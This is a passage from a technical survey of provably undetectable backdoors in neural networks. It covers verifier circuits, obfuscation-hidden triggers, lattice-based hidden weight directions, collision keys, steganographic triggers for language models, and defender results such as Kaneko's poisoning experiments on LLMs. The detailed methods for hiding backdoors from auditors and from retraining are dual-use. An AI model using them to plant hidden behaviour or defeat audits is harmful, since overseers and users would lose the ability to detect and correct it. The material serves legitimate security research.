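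Verifying a signature may take many steps, and therefore many network layers. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by redefining the signature to include a transcript of the verification. The network then checks all the steps in parallel, each involving only a few bits, and takes the AND of the results. This gives the verifier a constant depth c, so backdooring a classifier of depth d produces a network of depth max(c, d). However, the attacker must fit the transcript into the altered part of the input, which makes the change much larger than 512 bits.

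An auditor who opened this network would find a block of neurons beside the classifier. The block has whole-number weights, forms a verification circuit, and connects to the classifier only at the output. A program that looked for such a block would distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones nearly every time, and the auditor could remove the block and keep the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the verifier or claim white-box undetectability for it.

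Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version that looks less like a digital circuit. In one lattice-based scheme, a signature is valid if certain sums of products of message bits and signature bits leave the required remainders when divided by a number q. The first layer computes the products. The second forms the sums, subtracts the required remainders and applies sin(πz/q) to each result z. This function is zero exactly when z is a multiple of q. The third layer checks that each sine is close to zero, and the fourth takes the AND of these checks. Because the verifier has only four layers, it fits inside most networks. They think this version looks more natural but could not prove that it is hard to detect, and sine functions in a loan classifier might make an auditor suspicious.

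### Surviving further training

A bank that never inspects the weights may still adjust them by running gradient descent on its own loan records. In most versions of the signature backdoor, this may improve the classifier but does not change the verifier, so the backdoor remains. None of the bank's records contains a valid signature, and the bank cannot make one, so the verifier always outputs "no". If the verifier's last neuron is a threshold or a ReLU (a unit that outputs zero for every negative input), small changes to the verifier's weights do not affect that output. The gradients for those weights are therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves them unchanged.

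Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more general theorem, which has nothing to do with backdoors in particular. Any network that outputs 0 or 1 can be rewritten so that gradient descent, with any loss function and for any number of steps, changes none of its weights. The rewritten network contains three copies of the original side by side, all reading the same input, and one new neuron that takes a majority vote:

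output = 1 if v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2, and 0 otherwise

Here v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the copies' outputs. Changing one weight inside a copy can change only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The unmodified copies always agree, so their votes add up to 0 or 3, and any voting-neuron threshold between those values gives the same result. The weight on one vote can take any value above −1/2, because the other two votes already contribute 2. A small change to any single weight therefore leaves the output the same on every input, so every partial derivative is zero, and by the chain rule so is the gradient of every loss. The new network is about three times as large as the old one and has one more layer.

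The theorem is less powerful than it sounds. A network with a hard 0-or-1 output already has a zero gradient almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a weight rarely moves the output across the threshold. Using three identical copies makes the gradient zero at the remaining points too, and keeps the output the same even when any one weight changes a lot. But engineers who fine-tune networks with hard thresholds usually substitute a smooth function when they compute gradients, which the theorem does not cover. A customer who noticed the three copies could also keep one and train that. The weaker result about the verifier is more useful to an attacker, because it lets the customer's training appear to work.

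### Obfuscation and the limits of its guarantee

To hide the verifier from someone who reads the weights, an attacker could try to scramble the whole network. Kalavasis and colleagues do this with indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. The obfuscator is an efficient randomised algorithm that turns a circuit C into another circuit, iO(C), with the same output on every input. If two circuits have the same size and behaviour, their obfuscated versions are computationally indistinguishable.

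For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and another x² + 2x + 1. If both are padded to the same size and then obfuscated, nobody can efficiently tell which formula the programmer started from.

The guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation covers only programs that agree on every input. A backdoored classifier disagrees with the honest one on activated inputs, even if such inputs are rare, so the guarantee does not directly apply to this pair. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore noted that simply obfuscating their signature backdoor would not prove white-box undetectability.

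### A lock that may have no key

Kalavasis and colleagues close the gap with a pseudorandom generator, a function G that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. With 128-bit seeds and 256-bit outputs, there are 2¹²⁸ seeds and 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so at most one string in 2¹²⁸ is an output of G.

The attacker stores a 256-bit string r in the classifier and reserves some low-order bits of the input for a seed and a signature. The resulting circuit, C_r, applies G to the seed in the input. If the result equals r and the signature on the high-order bits is valid, C_r returns the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves like the honest classifier C.

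The attacker draws a secret seed s and stores r = G(s), so that s opens the lock. If r were truly random instead, then almost certainly no seed would produce it. The lock would have no key, and C_r would agree with C on every input. That gives a chain of three indistinguishable programs:

iO(C) ≈ iO(C_r) with r random ≈ iO(C_r) with r = G(s)

The first step follows from the definition of obfuscation, because the two circuits compute the same function. The second follows from the security of G. A distinguisher that could tell the last two programs apart could also tell G's outputs from random strings, by using the string it received as r, then building and obfuscating C_r. An auditor who reads every weight therefore cannot efficiently tell whether any input triggers the backdoor, or whether the program checks for a trigger at all.

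The backdoor would be undetectable even without the signature, but the seed would then be an ordinary password that anyone who saw one activated input could reuse. The signature prevents this, making the backdoor non-replicable as well as undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues had left achieving both properties with natural training procedures as an open problem.

Obfuscators work on digital circuits, so Kalavasis and colleagues round each input to k binary digits and compile the trained network into a circuit. If the network is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes at most L times as much as its input, rounding shifts the output by at most L/2ᵏ. The attacker then inserts the lock into the circuit, obfuscates the result, and converts it back into a ReLU network.

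Converting the circuit back into a ReLU network is awkward because ReLU networks compute continuous functions, whereas a binary digit jumps from 0 to 1. The new network therefore evaluates the circuit at 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of an n-number input and takes the median of the outputs, because most of the copies are not near a jump. A 784-pixel image requires 1,569 evaluations of the obfuscated circuit.

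### Language models

Because a prompt has no low-order bits in which to hide a seed, Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, a method for hiding a string of bits in a prompt and reading it back. For example, a word with its usual spelling could stand for 0 and the same word with a common typo for 1. The backdoored program contains an honest language model and a malicious one. It decodes the hidden bits of each prompt, applies G to them, and passes the prompt to the malicious model if the result equals r. The proof of white-box undetectability is the same as before.

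With 128-bit seeds, this simple code needs a prompt with 128 suitable words, about half of them misspelled. A subtler code might make the prompt look less odd, but Kalavasis and colleagues assume that one exists and do not build it. They also drop the signature, because text does not divide naturally into an important part to sign and an unimportant part to overwrite. Anyone who recovers the seed from one prompt can therefore hide it in other prompts. Draguns and colleagues (2024) also proposed cryptographic backdoors for language models.

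### The price of an obfuscated honest model

The white-box guarantee holds only among obfuscated networks, so it matters whether an honest seller would obfuscate its network. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that a company might, to protect its designs and any private training data that the weights reveal, much as Microsoft ships Office as machine code without the source.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa object in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the honest models must then contain obfuscated circuits too, which makes them contrived. The definition of obfuscation also compares only programs of equal size, so the honest seller must pad the classifier until it is as large as a backdoored one. For a language model, the padding has to be as large as a second model. A bank could reasonably refuse to buy such a model. The theorem is then best read as a warning that a customer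 who lets a seller obfuscate a model to protect trade secrets gives up the ability to audit it, even with access to every weight.

No seller can make that offer yet. Kalavasis and colleagues rely on a 2021 result by Jain, Lin and Sahai that iO exists if several well-studied problems are hard. The obfuscator runs in polynomial time, but the polynomial is enormous. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa consider the construction far from practical, and Choudhary and colleagues call iO impractical. PSE's *Machina iO*, a 2026 roadmap from an Ethereum research group trying to make iO practical, still classes the work as research and puts its own completion at 10%.

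Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. They suggest that heuristic obfuscation, which makes code hard to read but has no proof of security, might give a practical version. That version would lose the guarantee, because the first step of the chain above depends on the formal definition of iO. They leave open whether a weaker and more efficient cryptographic tool could replace iO.

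## Proofs that a backdoor can be hidden in the randomness of training

Obfuscation hides a backdoor by making every model unreadable, whether or not it has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues give another white-box construction that leaves the model readable. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and changes only how the random numbers are drawn. This works for models that keep some of those random numbers after training, such as networks whose first layer is random and never trained.

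### Random Fourier features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a cheap substitute for kernel methods, which classify an input by measuring its similarity to many training examples. Take an input x with d coordinates, such as the numbers in a loan application. The trainer draws m weight vectors g₁, …, g_m, with every entry from a standard normal distribution, and m phases b₁, …, b_m, each uniform between 0 and 1. Feature number i is

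φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Training leaves the weight vectors and phases alone and chooses only the output weights w₁, …, w_m. The classifier is

h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x))

A positive sum, or score, means "approve" and a negative one means "deny".

The features encode similarity: if two inputs are a distance r apart, the product of their features averages ½·exp(−2π²r²), a bell curve in r. With enough features, a linear classifier trained on them performs about as well as a kernel method that computes this bell curve for pairs of examples. The backdoor works with any linear-classifier method the trainer uses to choose the output weights, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

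### Weights with a hidden direction

An auditor expects the weight vectors to look like Gaussian noise. Goldwasser and colleagues replace them with vectors that look the same but have a secret regularity. They take this regularity from the Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) problem, which *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) introduced.

CLWE is a real-valued relative of Learning With Errors (LWE), a standard problem in lattice-based cryptography. In LWE, a solver sees many random vectors of whole numbers. Each comes with its inner product with a secret vector, slightly wrong and reduced to its remainder modulo some number q. The solver must recover the secret, or at least tell these results from random numbers. In CLWE, each vector y is Gaussian and comes with the number

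z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e  (mod 1)

where u is a secret direction of length 1, γ is a scaling factor and e is a small Gaussian error. "Mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The solver must distinguish such pairs from pairs in which z is a random number between 0 and 1.

To make weights for a backdoored classifier, the attacker in effect keeps only the vectors y for which z is very close to ½, and then discards z. With the backdoor key k = γu, every surviving vector g satisfies

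⟨g, k⟩ ≈ a whole number + ½

These vectors lie on thin, evenly spaced parallel layers perpendicular to the hidden direction, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In 100 dimensions, Goldwasser and colleagues' choice of γ = 2√100 = 20 puts the layers 0.05 apart. A Gaussian with standard deviation 1 has about 120 such layers between −3 and 3.

Anyone who knows the direction can project the weight vectors onto it and see the layers. Projecting onto a direction that is off by 3 degrees blurs the layers together, and in 100 dimensions a random guess comes that close with a probability below 1 in 10¹²⁰. Averages and correlations do not reveal the direction either, because the layers are so fine that the variance along it is still 1, up to an exponentially small error. Detectors that look for directions of unusual variance therefore find nothing.

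The attacker also wants to change few of the input's coordinates, so they secretly pick s of the d coordinates, put the pancakes there and fill the rest of each weight vector with ordinary Gaussian numbers. The key is then zero outside the chosen coordinates and has length 2√s. Goldwasser and colleagues allow s to be any fixed root of d. For a million coordinates, the cube root gives 100 altered coordinates and a key of length 20. However, the hidden pattern then has only 100 dimensions, so changing fewer coordinates leaves the auditor a smaller lattice problem to solve.

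### Why adding the key flips every cosine

To activate the backdoor on an input x, the key holder submits x + k. Write θ for the angle 2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) that a feature had before, and suppose that ⟨g, k⟩ is exactly j + ½ for some whole number j. The new feature is

cos(θ + 2π(j + ½)) = cos(θ + 2πj + π) = −cos(θ)

Adding full turns to a cosine's angle does not change its value, and adding a half turn reverses its sign. The whole number j may differ between weight vectors, but the half turn is common to all of them. Every feature therefore changes sign, and so does the score, whatever the output weights are.

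Suppose three features have values 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, and their output weights are 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2. The score is 0.48 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.23, which means "approve". After the key holder adds k, the score becomes −0.23, which means "deny". The same step turns a denial into an approval.

The inner products are close to half-integers, but not exactly equal to them. If each is off by at most τ and the output weights form a vector of length 1, the new score differs from the exact negative by at most 2πτ√m. The attack could therefore fail on an input whose score was nearly zero. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that every valid input has a score of at least some inverse polynomial in m, and they choose τ small enough to keep the error below that threshold. They note that on inputs closer to the boundary, an attacker could use standard searches for adversarial examples.

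The key consists of arbitrary real numbers, which limits where the attack applies. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, which carries out the construction in ordinary numerical software, notes that the input must still be meaningful to the model after the key is added. For example, an attacker can add 0.37 to a sensor reading more easily than to an applicant's number of children, which should be a whole number.

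### From a detector to a lattice algorithm

An efficient detector for these backdoors would also reveal whether a set of vectors is all Gaussian or all pancakes. Someone could use the vectors as the first layer of a classifier, draw the phases, train the output weights on any data and run the detector on the result. The classifier is honest if the vectors are Gaussian and backdoored if they are pancakes, so the detector distinguishes the two kinds of vectors with the same advantage as the two kinds of classifiers, even though it also sees the training data.

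The argument also covers vectors whose pattern lies in only a few coordinates. Given vectors from a 100-dimensional Gaussian pancake distribution, anyone can choose 100 random positions among a million, put each vector's entries there, and fill the other positions with Gaussian numbers. The same procedure turns Gaussian vectors into longer Gaussian vectors. The pattern is therefore no easier to detect in the longer vectors than in the original ones.

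*Continuous LWE* completes the argument by showing that an efficient CLWE solver would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating lattice problems, such as finding the length of the shortest vector, to within a polynomial factor on every lattice. A key generator draws random instances, which can be easy even when a problem is hard in the worst case. If random CLWE instances were easy, these lattice problems would be easy for a quantum computer even in the worst case.

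Because this argument produces a quantum algorithm, it left open whether a fast CLWE solver would also give a fast algorithm for lattice problems on ordinary computers. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) addressed this question by turning LWE samples directly into CLWE samples, so existing non-quantum results about LWE carry over. Bruna, Regev and colleagues had originally hoped that CLWE might lead to new lattice algorithms. They reported that some recent statistical algorithms solve problems that include or nearly include CLWE, but none had improved on the best lattice algorithms.

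The backdoor is hidden only computationally. An auditor with unlimited time could find the hidden direction by trying all directions on a fine grid, because a moderate number of weight vectors contains enough information to identify it.

### Honest computation with dishonest randomness

A proof that the company ran the specified algorithm on the bank's records does not by itself rule out this backdoor, because the company runs that algorithm on those records even when it plants the backdoor. The proof helps only if it also covers where the random numbers came from, or if, as Alam and Saalmann suggest, an honest party supplies them.

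The backdoor is much less secure once someone uses it, because any customer or bank with both an original application and its altered version can subtract the first from the second to get the key.

The bank can then prove that someone tampered with the classifier. It computes the fractional part of ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ for every weight vector gᵢ. If the weight vectors were sampled honestly and k is independent of them, the fractional parts are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so each has about a 2% chance of falling within 0.01 of ½. The probability that a thousand all do is below 1 in 10¹⁶⁰⁰. A company that sells its "profile-cleaning" service even once therefore risks exposing a backdoor that no audit of the weights could have found.

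### A version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues give a second example to show that the approach does not depend on cosines. Its features are ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩), and the classifier outputs "approve" if the average feature exceeds a threshold.

In honest training, the weight vectors are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. The attacker picks a secret unit vector v with few non-zero entries and draws weights whose variance along v is 1 + θ. Adding a multiple λv to an input makes its inner products with the weight vectors vary more. Since the ReLU sets negative values to zero, this larger spread raises the average output and can push it over the threshold. The backdoor can only turn denials into approvals.

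Detecting the direction of extra variance is the sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) problem. With many more samples than coordinates, or a large θ, standard statistics would find the direction. Goldwasser and colleagues choose sizes for which detection would refute the planted clique conjecture. This conjecture is about random graphs in which each pair of points is joined with probability ½. According to the conjecture, no efficient algorithm can tell whether someone has added a group of points that are all joined to one another, if the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points in the graph. The conjecture covers only random instances, so it lacks the worst-case support that CLWE has. Choudhary and colleagues use the same statistical problem in their image classifiers.

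### What the key is worth

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures what a key is worth by the backdoor's strength. For a backdoor that flips labels, this amounts to

strength = smallest change with which an efficient outsider flips the label / change that the key holder needs

The key gives real power only if the strength is above one. The CLWE backdoor's strength is below one, an observation that Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

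The cosine formula shows how an outsider can do so well. The outsider can add a random Gaussian step of length about 1 to any input. Averaged over such steps, each cosine is multiplied by exp(−2π²), or about 3 in a billion, because the angles turn by random amounts of roughly a full circle. The average score is then practically zero, so positive and negative scores must balance, and a few random tries should soon find a step that flips the answer. Such a step is shorter than the backdoor key, which has length 20 in the example above and is never shorter than 2 in the construction.

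This is consistent with Goldwasser and colleagues' argument that natural adversarial examples require changes of about √d, because that figure is an upper limit for classifiers in general, and a particular classifier can be far more fragile. In a cosine network, two inputs half a unit apart already have almost no similarity, so a shift of length 20 is very large for the network even though it is small compared with √d = 1,000. The key still has the advantage of flipping the classification of nearly every input at the first attempt, without querying the model.

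The ReLU version has a similar problem. For an input of length 1, the average feature is about 0.40. With θ = 1 and λ = 3, the key holder raises it to about 1.74. An outsider who multiplies the input by four, also a change of length 3, raises it to 1.60. The key's advantage in this network is at most a factor of roughly √(1 + θ), or 1.4.

In his lecture slides *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan requires that flipping labels be hard without the key. He lists white-box undetectable backdoors for classifiers as an open problem, although he co-authored the 2022 paper. The theorem about random Fourier features still holds, but it does not prove that the tampering helps the attacker much.

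### Collisions instead of flipped labels

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa construct a strong backdoor whose key gives its holder a different power, the ability to find collisions, which are pairs of different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, describe collisions and flipped labels as duals, since a collision involves distant inputs with similar outputs and a flipped label involves nearby inputs with different outputs.

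The cosine network can illustrate both. If the attacker draws weight vectors whose inner products with the key are close to whole numbers instead of half-integers, adding the key shifts every angle by full turns and leaves all the features unchanged. In the original construction, where the inner products are close to half-integers, adding the key twice has the same effect.

Collisions matter most for embedding networks, which turn an image or text into a list of numbers so that similar items get similar lists. Vaikuntanathan gives the example of NeuralHash, which Apple presented in 2021 for matching photos on phones against a database of banned images. Someone who can find an unrelated picture with the same output as a banned one can frame a phone's owner.

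Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove their theorem for deep networks that satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by an m × n matrix A of independent standard normal numbers, with m much smaller than n, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers, taken together, are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they stretch or shrink distances only by bounded factors.
- Every input is a list of n whole numbers from a bounded range.

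A random compressing layer is a familiar tool that, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, reduces the dimension of data while approximately preserving the distances between points. But a matrix with fewer rows than columns always sends some non-zero vectors to zero, and anyone can find them by solving linear equations. The vectors found this way usually have fractional entries, so the restriction to whole numbers rules out this easy method. The restriction is also realistic for images, whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255.

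The upper bound in the bi-Lipschitz condition ensures that a near-collision in the first layer remains one at the output. The lower bound ensures that the later layers create no collisions of their own, which outsiders might find more easily. It also rules out later layers that compress, such as the last layer of a typical classifier with ten categories. Embedding networks can avoid such layers, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa demonstrated the backdoor on an embedding network for small images of clothing.

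### Planting a vector that the first layer nearly cancels

The backdoor key is a list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, adding z to any input x barely changes the first layer's output, and the later layers cannot magnify the change much.

Finding such a z for a given Gaussian matrix is computationally hard. The attacker therefore works backwards, choosing z first and then building the matrix around it one row at a time:

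1. Choose the signs in z with fair coin tosses.
2. For each row, draw a tiny target b, which will be the row's inner product with z.
3. Draw an ordinary Gaussian vector v, and use v + ((b − ⟨v, z⟩)/n)·z as the row.

For example, let v = (0.9, −0.4, 1.3, 0.2), z = (+1, +1, −1, +1) and b = 0. The inner product ⟨v, z⟩ is −0.6, so the attacker adds 0.15·z and gets (1.05, −0.25, 1.15, 0.35), whose inner product with z is zero. The correction is far less visible in a realistic layer. It changes each weight by about 0.01 when n = 10,000, while the weights have a standard deviation of 1.

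The attacker draws each target b from a Gaussian with variance n, restricted to the range from −κ√n to κ√n. The rows are then distributed as Gaussian vectors conditioned on |⟨a, z⟩| ≤ κ√n for this z. Everything after the first layer follows the honest training algorithm.

### Counting solutions

The proof of undetectability compares the planted matrix with an honest one. A sign vector is a solution for a matrix A if its inner product with every row lies between −κ√n and κ√n. In an honest matrix, a fixed sign vector meets this condition for one row with probability q, and for all m rows with probability qᵐ. There are 2ⁿ sign vectors, so an honest matrix has 2ⁿqᵐ solutions on average. This is at least 1 as long as q ≥ 2^(−n/m), and q is roughly proportional to κ. The attacker can therefore set κ to about 2^(−n/m), where honest matrices usually have solutions too, and differs from an honest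 trainer only in knowing one.

Planting does distort the distribution of A. If N(A) is the number of solutions for A, then

planted density of A = Gaussian density of A × N(A) / average of N

A matrix with twice the average number of solutions is twice as likely to be produced, because twice as many of the attacker's choices of z lead to it. A matrix with no solutions is never produced. If every matrix had the same number of solutions, the planted and honest distributions would be identical. Some cryptographic hash functions have this property because of their algebraic symmetry, but arithmetic with real numbers does not provide it. The proof must therefore show that N, the number of solutions, varies little between matrices.

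The standard measure of this variation is the average of N² divided by the square of the average of N. It depends on pairs of sign vectors. Let ρ be the inner product of two sign vectors divided by n, so that ρ is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. If a row nearly cancels one of the two, the probability that it also nearly cancels the other rises by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − ρ²). Over m rows, the factor is

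(1 − ρ²)^(−m/2) ≈ 1 + mρ²/2

For two random sign vectors, ρ² averages 1/n, so the ratio is about 1 + m/(2n). Most of the variation comes from the vast number of almost perpendicular pairs, each with a tiny correlation. Nearly identical pairs are strongly correlated, since a row that cancels one vector almost cancels the other, but they are so rare that they add little to it.

A standard inequality converts this ratio into a bound on the total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any distinguisher can have, whatever its computing power. The bound is of order √(m/n), with an extra logarithmic factor in the rigorous version. Honest and backdoored training differ only in how the trainer draws A, so the same bound holds for an auditor who sees the entire trained network.

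Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also show that the bound is nearly the best possible, with a simple test that achieves an advantage of this order. The auditor sums the squares of all the first-layer weights. Each honest row contributes n on average, while a planted row contributes about n − 1 because it has almost no component in the direction of z.

### What outsiders cannot find

The strength of this backdoor is the smallest distance that an efficient outsider can find between the outputs for two inputs, divided by the largest distance between the outputs for x and x + z. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove that this ratio grows like 2^(n/m), assuming that LWE is hard.

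If an outsider finds two inputs with nearly equal outputs, the lower Lipschitz bound implies that A maps their difference, a non-zero vector of small integers, to nearly zero. Earlier work showed that finding such a vector for a random Gaussian matrix would solve lattice problems in the worst case. Vaikuntanathan describes a gap between the solutions that exist and those an efficient algorithm can find, and the trainer's key is well inside this gap.

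This argument applies to honest matrices, but the outsider has a planted one. A small total variation distance between the two distributions is not enough to extend the argument to planted matrices. At a distance of 0.1, for example, an outsider might find collisions in 5% of planted networks and in no honest ones. The solution-counting ratio gives a stronger guarantee. An outsider who succeeds with probability p on planted matrices must succeed with probability at least about p² on honest ones. A 5% success rate on planted matrices would imply at least about 0.25% on honest ones, which is still enough to break the lattice assumption.

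### A layer with 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs

With n = 10,000 and m = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the distance bound is √(100/10,000) = 0.1, so no distinguisher, however powerful, identifies the backdoored network more than 55% of the time. The strength is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The full theorem divides this strength by roughly √(nm), which is 1,000 here, and by the distortion of the later layers. If those layers preserved distances perfectly, the strength would be about 10²⁷.

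An outsider who changes one coordinate by 1 moves the first layer's output by about √100 = 10, whereas the key holder can change all 10,000 coordinates by 1 and move it by only about 10⁻²⁷. On real hardware, rounding errors would prevent such precise cancellation, since ordinary 32-bit weights have about seven significant digits.

| First-layer outputs (m) | Distance bound √(m/n) | 2^(n/m) | After dividing by √(nm) |
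|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁷ |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1,024 | 0.3 |

With 1,000 outputs instead of 100, the auditor's possible advantage triples and the backdoor's guaranteed strength falls below one. Compressing to fewer outputs therefore helps the attacker by limiting the auditor's possible advantage and raising the backdoor's guaranteed strength.

The guarantee weakens as the network gets deeper. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope, often 0.01, so each layer of them may shrink distances by a factor of up to 100. Thirteen such layers reduce the guaranteed strength in this example by a factor of 10²⁶, and a fourteenth would bring it below one. This is a worst-case bound, so an outsider would not necessarily do that well against a deeper network.

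The distance bound of 0.1 is small but far from negligible. In the sum-of-squares test, an honest first layer gives 1,000,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and a planted one gives about 999,900, so the test is right only about 51% of the time on a single network. But if a regulator averaged the results from some 1,800 networks from the same trainer, each with its own random layer, the gap would be three standard deviations. The statistical guarantee covers auditors with unlimited computing power, but it weakens as they test more networks. With CLWE backdoors, no efficient test could detect the backdoor even with as many networks as it could feasibly examine.

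The key's use to an attacker is also less clear. Adding z changes each pixel of an image by one step out of 255, so the two colliding images look the same. The key holder can make a visible difference by adding a multiple of z, but this only superimposes the same noise pattern more strongly. That could let someone badly degrade an image without noticeably changing the network's output, but it would not let them frame a phone's owner, which would require making an innocent photo match a banned one of their choice. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa leave open whether a trainer can plant stronger forms of control.

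### Proving who trained a model

The trainer can also use z to prove that they trained the model. Once the trainer publishes z, anyone can run the network on z and on the all-zero input and check that the outputs are nearly equal. This takes two queries and no access to the weights. If LWE is hard, nobody else can efficiently produce a vector that passes this check, even after reading every weight.

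The marked network is statistically the same as an unmarked one, within the distance bound. Unlike the ownership marks of Adi and colleagues, this proof does not require training the network to give wrong answers on secret inputs.

Publishing z works only once, because anyone who has seen it can present it as their own. For repeated use, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa propose zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why. The trainer would prove that they know a suitable z while keeping it secret. People who had watched many such proofs still could not produce a new one. Zero-knowledge proofs about arbitrary computations are slow, but here the statement concerns only two runs of the network, so Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa expect an efficient version to be possible.

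The theorem rules out false claims by others, but it does not guarantee that the mark survives changes a thief makes to the model. A thief who added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every first-layer weight in the example above would shift each entry of Az by about 10, which would ruin the near-collision, perhaps with a modest loss of accuracy. An honest company that uses the mark to prove it trained the model also shows that it holds the key to a backdoor in it.

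## Theorems on what a defender can still do

Besides detecting a backdoor, a defender may want to work out its trigger rule, recognise a triggering input when it arrives, or remove the backdoor without finding it. Each task has its own theorems, some of which favour the defender.

### Detecting a backdoor or finding a trigger

Detection can be hard even without cryptography. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers a simple image backdoor, a small patch of fixed pixel values that forces one answer whatever the rest of the image contains. The paper proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has such a patch, given all its weights, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most complexity theorists believe is harder than NP-complete. An auditor who guesses the right patch must still check that it works on every possible image.

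That theorem is a worst-case result, so the question is hard for some networks but could be easy for the ones attackers produce. Cryptographic undetectability proofs, by contrast, cover the networks that the attacker's algorithm generates. An answer to the question may also tell the auditor little. In the construction of *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, honest networks usually contain the same kind of weakness as backdoored ones, so finding it would not show that anyone had planted it.

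An auditor might accept any trigger that works, planted or not. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) defines success this way and measures how many queries to the model it takes. Against the signature backdoor, even this easier goal would require forging a signature, unless the classifier had a weakness before the attack.

### Reconstructing the trigger rule

Many attackers plant backdoors by poisoning the training data with examples in which every prompt that satisfies a secret rule has a malicious response. The model then learns the backdoor through ordinary training. Let V(x) = 1 if prompt x satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Kaneko asks whether V could work like a signature check, so that the attacker can produce triggers at will but nobody else can work out the rule. This is impossible if V influences training only through the labels V(x), which determine which examples get the malicious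 response.

More precisely, the attacker draws inputs from a distribution D, labels each one with V, and runs a training procedure, Train, on the resulting sample S. The attacker may choose D to suit the rule. The architecture, the starting weights and all other random choices must be independent of V. Let B(M, x) be a quick check of whether model M gives the malicious response to x. Suppose the finished backdoor fails to fire on a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fires by mistake on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Kaneko's lemma states that the program

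h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

predicts V(x) with an error rate of at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁.

This holds because h trains a model on S and outputs whether the model's backdoor fires on x, so h makes a mistake exactly when the backdoor does. Training and checking are both efficient, and h uses no information about V except the labels in S. The attacker's training procedure is therefore an efficient algorithm for learning V from examples.

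If a backdoor fires on 95% of triggers and 2% of other prompts, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can train a copy of the trigger rule V that is wrong at most 5% of the time. If no efficient algorithm can learn V from examples, Train cannot learn it either, so the attacker cannot install the backdoor. This argument requires a limit on false alarms, because a model that gives the malicious response to every prompt never misses a trigger but has not learned V.

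Basing the rule on a secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is in the system prompt, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each prompt was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the products, and counted the list as a trigger if the sum modulo 1,024 was at least 512. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule depended only on the number in one secret position. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker and the defender fine-tuned copies of the same base model on samples of equal size, and the defender trained its copy to answer "yes" or "no".

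With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new prompts, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both sides stayed within two percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. The attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training prompts correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

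The hard rule is a small instance of a lattice problem, but 16 numbers are too few for cryptographic hardness. The rule is hard to learn by gradient descent, which both sides used. A better algorithm might recover the weights from the examples, although the attacker still could not have installed the rule by fine-tuning.

A second experiment used rules that require up to ten particular strings to appear together in a prompt. It tried example counts from 30 to 10,000, each roughly three times the last. To reach 95% accuracy, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker, and never more than the next count up. Kaneko also tested three published attacks. Average accuracy was 86% for the attacker and 84% for the defender when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words.

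The lemma is short because its assumptions are strong. One is that the defender has labelled examples from D, including triggers. Kaneko measured what happens when the defender has to find the triggers using Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for likely ones. For rules with one or two strings, the defender needed no extra examples. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many, and for ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000.

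The other main assumption is that the rule enters the model only through the training labels. An attacker can also write it into the weights, tamper with the randomness of training, optimise the training inputs against a secret key, or have the model call an outside service. The signature and random-feature backdoors both use such channels.

### Recognising a triggering input

A bank that cannot find triggers in advance might still recognise one when it arrives. Christiano and colleagues study this task as a game over a class F of classifiers that answer 0 or 1:

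1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original classifier f from F.
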